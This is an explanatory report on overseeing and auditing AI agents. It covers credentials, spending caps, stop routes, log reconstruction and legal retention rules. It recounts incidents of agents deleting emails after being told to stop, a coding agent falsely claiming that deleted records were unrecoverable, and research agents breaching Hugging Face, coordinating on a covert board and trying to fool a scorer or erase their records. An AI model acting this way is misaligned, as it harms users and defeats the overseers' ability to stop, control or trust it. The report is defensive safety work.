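The most dependable limit is a credential that grants few permissions and expires soon. According to OpenAI's timeline, the anonymous access tokens its agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year. Tokens valid for an hour would have been better, but not by much if the server had issued a new one to anyone who asked, because expiry limits an agent only when something outside the agent decides whether to renew its access.

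Narrow permissions are harder to get right because a firm has to work out what each job needs. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes a Google DeepMind proposal for "Delegation Capability Tokens". Each handover in an agent's plan would come with a specification of what is permitted, based on the task above it, not the wording of the user's request. The printing firm's token for paying October's invoices might let the agent read orders and pay approved suppliers but not change an order. The agent would then have had to report the £180 discrepancy to somebody, whether or not the monitor was working.

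However, the agent was originally asked to correct clerical errors, and a token that blocks all changes also blocks those corrections. A narrow token also does not fully prevent safety drift, which is Huang's larger concern.

Spending caps work best when the bank enforces them. A cap of £1,000 on each payment would still let an unwatched agent make twenty payments of £900, totalling £18,000. A cap of £2,000 a day limits the firm's daily loss to that amount, however many payments the agent attempts. A rate cap does the same for actions that don't involve money. If the mail server allows an agent to delete 20 messages an hour, the agent can delete at most 60 during a three-hour monitoring outage.

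Making an agent's actions reversible reduces the harm from its mistakes but not the number of mistakes. The firm's file server could keep deleted files for 30 days in a folder that the agent can't empty. Somebody also has to know that recovery is possible. In a case Huang recounts, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives from an investor's database and wrongly told him that he could not get them back. If he had believed it, he would have lost the records permanently.

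A local recorder preserves the evidence needed for such a recovery. It is a separate program, on the agent's machine or a neighboring one, that writes to a disk the agent has no permission to change. The recorder doesn't restrain the agent by itself, but it allows a sensible rule under which the agent can continue within its caps if only the network fails, but stops if the recorder fails as well. Because a local disk doesn't depend on the network, this rule should halt the agent much less often than one that requires a live link.

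Finally, the firm can plan a safe state, in which the agent's work can wait without doing damage. For the migration, this means finishing the current batch, releasing any locks and leaving a list of what remains. Ordinary software should carry out these steps, because a model that controls its own shutdown is still acting without a monitor.

### What uncrewed aircraft do when they lose their link

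Aviation has long required plans for this situation. A pilot on the ground sends commands to an uncrewed aircraft over an uplink, and the aircraft sends back its status over a downlink. *N JO 7110.724 5 2 9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notice to air traffic controllers, classifies failure of either link as "lost link". The FAA cancelled the notice in 2017 because it had moved the material into its main order for controllers, according to the agency's record of *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016).

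Overseers of agents could adopt this definition. An overseer who can see every action but can't get a stop command through has lost the link, just like a pilot who can see the aircraft's position but can't steer it.

When the link fails, the aircraft performs what the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) calls a "predictable or planned maneuver". CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for flight instructors, lists the minimum contents of the plan:

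- the route the aircraft will fly and the altitudes it will use;
- points where it will circle;
- how people will communicate in the meantime;
- places to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft.

Some aircraft also switch their transponder, which identifies them to controllers, to code 7400. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* instructs controllers who see the code to look up the aircraft's procedure, help the aircraft carry it out and tell a supervisor. If the aircraft departs from its procedure, controllers follow the order's emergency rules. Because procedures vary by aircraft, the FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* requires that each operator's authorisation include them and that controllers have the information in its simplest form.

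The printing firm could copy much of this. Its agent's gateway could mark every request sent during an outage as "unmonitored", and the bank and the order database could respond with stricter rules. The people who run those systems, not just the agent's developer, would need to know in advance what the agent will do, so that a bookkeeper who finds an order table locked can understand why.

The comparison fails in several ways. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its plan has to include further movement, whereas most agents can pause between steps. Controllers can often follow the aircraft on radar and keep other traffic away from it, but an agent that loses its telemetry may become invisible while other programs go on using the same database. The aircraft also follows a program that people have checked in advance. A model generates the agent's next step, and a lost-link instruction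 in the prompt is only text that the model may misread or lose.

Even in aviation, procedures for losing the control link are not fully uniform. An advisory committee's report posted on the FAA's website recommended that the agency develop standardised ones. The existing rules are a reason to plan and publish an agent's response to an outage, but they are not evidence that any particular response would be safe.

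### A stop command that went unheeded

An agent can also keep working while someone watches and tries to stop it. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email, calendars and other accounts and takes instructions by chat. OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini in her home, and she messaged it from her phone.

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her real inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explained that the larger inbox had triggered compaction, which shortens older context, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

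The agent began clearing the inbox. Futurism's *Safety Last* reproduces parts of the chat, in which Yue wrote "Stop don't do anything" and the agent replied that it would keep looping until everything old was gone. She then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", which did not work either. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She ran to the Mac mini and ended every process on it.

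Some accounts exaggerate the damage. Ahmed quotes a speaker at a technology conference who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent itself wrote afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". An agent's account of its own conduct isn't reliable either, but archived messages still exist, and many mail services keep trashed ones for several weeks.

Yue saw the deletions as they happened, understood them and decided at once to stop the agent. Of the eight links, only the stop command failed, probably because of OpenClaw's design. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a stop request works only if it is the whole message and matches a phrase on a fixed list. By default, the software passes any other message sent during a run to the model before its next turn, so whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.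 Another setting holds the message until the run has ended.

*AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that other users told Yue a plain "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, a test version released just after the incident, adds "stop openclaw" to the recognised phrases and allows for punctuation. The release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as the example (OpenClaw, 2026). They don't mention Yue, but the match with her messages suggests that the model had received those messages as ordinary conversation.

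The longer list is only a modest improvement, because an alarmed user might type "stop deleting my emails", which is still not on it. Even a recognised phrase may not end background processes. OpenClaw's documentation says to end those by asking the agent to run a kill command, so the request passes through the same agent the user is trying to stop.

Ending the processes by hand may not stop the task permanently either. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2 state that eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but a user in Yue's position should also check that the task is gone before restarting the program.

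A stop command should therefore have a route that does not run through the model. A button on the phone could make the gateway refuse all further calls and cancel the agent's credentials, then end the harness and every process it started. The gateway should reply with the time of the last call it allowed, so the user knows the command arrived. To test the route, the firm can press the button while a harmless background script is running and count the effects that follow.

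Giving the agent read-only access to her mail would have served Yue better than any stop button. The agent could still have made the suggestions she wanted, and it could not have deleted any mail even if compaction removed an instruction from the conversation.

### When nobody answers the page

A stop command also needs somebody to give it. Until an automatic system exists, agents keep running if nobody answers the page. OpenAI plans a system that would end evaluations automatically if staff did not answer a page within a short period, much as a lease stops an agent when the log store does not respond.

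The two mechanisms cover different failures. Automatic termination needs an alert to start, so it does nothing if the monitor is down. A lease covers that case but keeps renewing if the records arrive and nobody responds to them. Neither would have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff did respond.

Termination also has to reach every affected run. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. An automatic system would probably need similar tools, because a timer that expires promptly is of little use if the software can't find the right runs.

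False alarms will sometimes end harmless work. If a monitor sends two false pages a night and staff miss one page in ten, the system will end about six harmless evaluations a month. That seems acceptable, because a company can usually run an evaluation again. But if a customer's agent is in the middle of a database migration, the automatic response should be to put it in the planned safe state rather than end the process abruptly.

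### Choosing a response for each kind of action

When a lease expires, the gateway can apply different rules to different calls. This is better than one setting for the whole agent, because there is much more reason to stop a payment than a price lookup. The rules below assume that a live monitor would normally watch the agent and that a local recorder still works. If the recorder fails too, the agent should go to its safe state and wait. The harness can call the model again only for work the rules still allow.

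| Kind of action | What happens when the monitor is lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Continue, except for confidential files and requests to outside servers | Most reads change nothing, but an agent could read the wages file now and reveal its contents later, and an outside request can itself carry data out |
| Reversible write | Continue up to a fixed number of changes, then finish the current batch and wait | Staff can undo a limited number of changes with the recorder's help |
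| Irreversible write | Start nothing new; finish work in progress only if a fixed script and time limit allow it | Later review can't repair the harm, but an abrupt stop may leave a system unusable |
| Payment | Refuse new payments, hold any that are queued, and ask the bank about any whose outcome is unknown | A short delay rarely costs much, while the firm may never recover a wrong payment |

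## Reconstructing a run afterwards

Once an agent has stopped, someone may need to work out what it did from the records that survive. Suppose an outage cost the printing firm records 6, 7 and 8 of the invoice run. The harness log now jumps from reading invoice 1042 to paying £4,860, and the firm's accountant wants to know what happened in between. After copying the surviving records so that nothing can overwrite them, she could proceed like this:

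1. Gather sources that don't depend on the harness, such as the order database's history, the mail server's log and the bank statement.
2. Put them on one clock. The bank dates the payment 09:14:22 and the harness dates it 09:14:52, so she adds 30 seconds to the bank's times.
3. Match effects to the missing records. The mail server logged a search at 09:14:25, and the database logged a change to order 78 at 09:14:31. These fit records 7 and 8.
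4. Account for the remainder. Nothing matches record 6. It was probably a lookup, because the database keeps a history of changes but not of reads.

Her report should state that she can prove the agent changed the order but has only inferred the lookup. She still doesn't know why the agent changed the order, because any reasoning it wrote before step 8 was lost with the records.

If records are numbered in sequence, gaps in the numbering show how many are missing. Without numbers, an investigator can estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Suppose the harness log contains 80 of the emails the agent sent in October and a mail archive contains 60, with 48 in both. The harness log then has 48 of the archive's 60 emails, or 80%. If it has the same share of all the emails, the agent sent about 100, and eight of them are in neither list. For lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ items with *m* in both,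 the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

This assumes that the lists lose items independently. If one outage removed the same emails from both, the estimate comes out too low.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had platform logs of what the agents did to its systems. While shutting the agents out, it also retrieved some of their logs from an outside code sandbox they used as a base. According to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes, investigators matched the actions in the agents' logs to shell commands and then to events in the platform logs.

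Hugging Face published the results on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), shows exactly 17,613 actions in nine phases. The investigators grouped these into about 6,280 clusters. Language models did much of the reading, and Hugging Face estimated that they finished in hours what would usually take days.

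The reconstruction is incomplete because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material. The published versions also leave out live credentials and internal hostnames, which is sensible but limits what outsiders can check.

Action logs also provided only weak evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. An agent that copies a dataset to find answers leaves much the same logs as one that copies it to study the scorer, which may explain why Hugging Face reached a different conclusion.

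Hugging Face also reports that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content. This is a stronger claim than the count of actions, because a single unrecorded access could make it false. The agents' partial logs cannot support it, so it depends on how completely Hugging Face recorded access to its own data.

### Evidence left in public

An outside threat-intelligence service later found more material in two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. It catalogued 544 files and recovered 510 of them (94%), according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. But the upload times span only eight hours and 36 minutes, or 8% of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. A recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing the total it is measured against.

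Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reconstructs a much larger collection of more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from public web links the agents had created. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings but had not known about the list of links, which had been publicly accessible for over two months.

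Hugging Face told the group that the material duplicated what it already had. If it did, that is good evidence that the company's reconstruction was fairly complete, because the links came from a source its investigators had not used. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had made the comparison. Comparing the two totals can't confirm the duplication, because one counts recovered pieces (80,000) and the other counts actions (17,613).

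### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI did its own reconstruction and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research access to two main sources.

One was OpenAI's 20 July copy of the agents' main message board. The relevant part of the package server held about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million of them began with the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues pieced together about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 other messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they examined the remaining 18.8 million entries and found no sign that agents had meant them as communication.

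The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set would exaggerate the share of the board's users that joined the attack, because agents that used the board for other purposes were less likely to match the search. On a later visit, the investigators received an overlapping set of 1,196, which OpenAI found by searching for the board's name.

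The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits on time and computing power. The investigators developed a method of estimating them and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Twenty calls are enough to reveal a large systematic error, but not to show that every estimate is close. The times of posts on the board can help with such estimates. If an agent posted messages at 14:00 and 14:10, everything between those two posts in its transcript happened within those ten minutes.

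Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers, the isolated environments in which they worked, had been reset during the runs. An unknown share of the transcripts ended early. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, and all eleven agents that an AI analyst had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. They also did not establish which cheating methods the agents finally used when they submitted their answers.

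When OpenAI replaced the compromised package server on 6 July, it erased the messages on the earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps. Copying the old server before replacing it would have preserved the messages without leaving the agents connected to it.

Agents could have altered or deleted messages on the later board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the package server by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this in earlier transcripts but never succeed. They consider significant tampering unlikely, although they had no transcripts from 19 July.

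### Tracing a hundred messages

To estimate how much the transcripts left out, Wijk and colleagues randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, that agents sent between 7 and 13 July. They then searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. The board served as a second list, like the mail archive in the earlier example.

They concluded that agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But an agent's transcript may not include every action it took. After allowing for these gaps, they estimated that they had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board.

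The two figures can differ. In a hypothetical random sample of 100 messages, 97 might come from agents whose transcripts are in the dataset, but those transcripts might show only 92 of the messages being written, because the other five fall in missing parts. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would then run from about 85% to 96%, so "a bit over 90%" is a reasonable summary but not a precise measurement.

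The estimate also covers only activity on the main board, and agents communicated in other ways, including through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of unauthorised communication through the package server, and the investigators' searches suggested that the outside channels carried a small minority of the total. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board would be hard to detect, because the search that produced most of the transcripts would have missed it.

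These gaps matter little for the conclusion that hundreds of agents cooperated, because the evidence already found would stand even if the missing messages were recovered. They matter more for claims that something never happened, such as the claim that no agent succeeded in deleting its own record.

### AI models as analysts

People could not have read this material in the time available. If the average transcript contained three million tokens, the full set would contain 3.9 billion, which would take one person about 195,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI eventually allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for a model to read everything in about ten minutes.

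Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, often in layers, with some agents directing others. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

The analysts made serious errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also misread a recurring label in the agents' messages as the name of a project phase, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

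Some errors made the agents look better than they were. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

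A further concern is that about 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of an analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have detected one. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have reduced this risk, but it would have given that model access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

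Spot checks by people are the obvious safeguard, and they work best on a random sample of the analysts' claims, including dull ones. If people checked 60 random claims and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. These checks would only measure errors in what the analysts wrote. To find what they overlooked, someone would also have to read some of the transcripts independently.

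### What an audit needs from the record

Much of this work would be easier with better records from the start. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record has to meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Applied to the invoice run, they look like this:

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the invoice log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Step 8 omits the amounts |
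| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | A blocked first attempt at the payment is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | No field shows whether anyone approved the change |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Every job uses the same account |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The agent can edit the log file |

Lifecycle coverage is the least familiar of these. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, meets a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the normal procedure or was trying to evade the policy.

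For policy checkability, the paper allows three answers: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the printing firm requires the bookkeeper's approval for every change to an order, but its log has no field for approvals and nothing else in the record shows them. Then nobody can use the log to decide whether any given change complied, however many changes it covers. A firm should therefore start with the rules it will need to check and work out which fields each rule requires.

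Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. The first comes from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. A program called Agent Audit examined the projects' code without running it and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier.

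These figures are weak evidence about the projects' logs, because a tool that accepts dangerous input can still record exactly what it received. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring security rather than auditability, but argue that a project lacking basic security is unlikely to meet the more demanding conditions. That is plausible, but testing it would require examining logs from actual runs.

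Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, the checks would add about 42 seconds to a run of 5,000 calls.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about 60 harmless calls in a 5,000-call run, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person two hours. Keeping the record therefore takes little work compared with deciding what to do about flagged calls. A firm that wanted only the record could let every call through.

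Implicit execution tracing is a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a shared report when the logs are lost and the text doesn't say. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key as the agent writes. An auditor with the keys can later move a window across the text, score each stretch for every agent's pattern, and look for the points where the best match changes.

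In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the reported attribution score was 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Random guessing would assign about 17% to 25% of tokens correctly. The other methods scored well below that, which suggests that this test used a stricter measure than the share of tokens assigned correctly. This makes the result hard to interpret, but it does not support relying on the method when identifiers are missing.

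Even a perfect version would recover only who wrote the text, so it could show which agent wrote the bookkeeper's summary but not whether the payment went out. It also has to be in place before the agents write anything, so a firm that rents its models would usually have to arrange it with the provider. Nian and colleagues do not present it as a substitute for logging.

### Incidents discovered late

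An investigation can begin only after someone notices that something happened. For incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, this took anything from days to months:

| Event | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When it became public | Event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start their first message board | 12 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | August | About 14 days |
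| Agents gain administrator access to the package server | 26 June | 5 July | August | 9 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI as its own agents' work | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | Up to 4 days; 7 to 11 days |
| Agents try to use the product of Parse, a start-up | June, exact day unknown | 11 September, by Parse | By 25 September | 73 to 102 days |
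| Agents leave attack material in public web links | July | Between 11 and 21 September, by the Swarm traces group | 25 September | About two months |

The last two rows are connected. Swarm traces recounts that Parse's staff came across the links from July while looking into the June activity. If Parse had deleted its logs after 60 days, any entries from June would have expired before it knew there was a reason to look.

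Anthropic has had similar delays. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The time from event to disclosure is only an upper limit on the time to discovery, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before announcing it.

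A list like this also makes delays look shorter than they are. An incident from June 2026 that takes a year to surface cannot appear on any list before June 2027. Some incidents will never appear because the only records of them expired before anyone looked.

### How long the law requires logs to last

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each is responsible only for the logs under its control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

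Every delay in the table is shorter than six months, so a log kept for that long would still have existed when someone discovered the incident. But it might not have contained what an investigator needed. Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it does not list the fields. It does require logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, to include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

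These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The printing firm's invoice agent probably would not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened the firm's job applicants probably would.

The duties have also not yet taken effect. The EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

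Even after those dates, the rules would probably not cover a repeat of the July tests. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so the exclusion for testing before release may not apply to it. However, a hacking test is not one of the listed high-risk uses.

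The Act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines these as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that escapes from a simulated test doesn't clearly fit that definition, even though its actions have real effects. This leaves a gap in the law for the kind of activity that led to the best-documented incident of 2026.

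For a firm outside these rules, six months is a sensible minimum, and a year would allow more time to discover problems. At 20 MB per run, a firm with 100 long runs a day would need only about 730 GB for a year's records. If it has to delete personal data sooner, it can still keep the identifiers and times of actions.

The firm also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident, because an investigation may require records that nobody requested at first. Wijk and colleagues received their most complete set of transcripts on their third visit, in mid-August, more than a month after the agents had set up the board.
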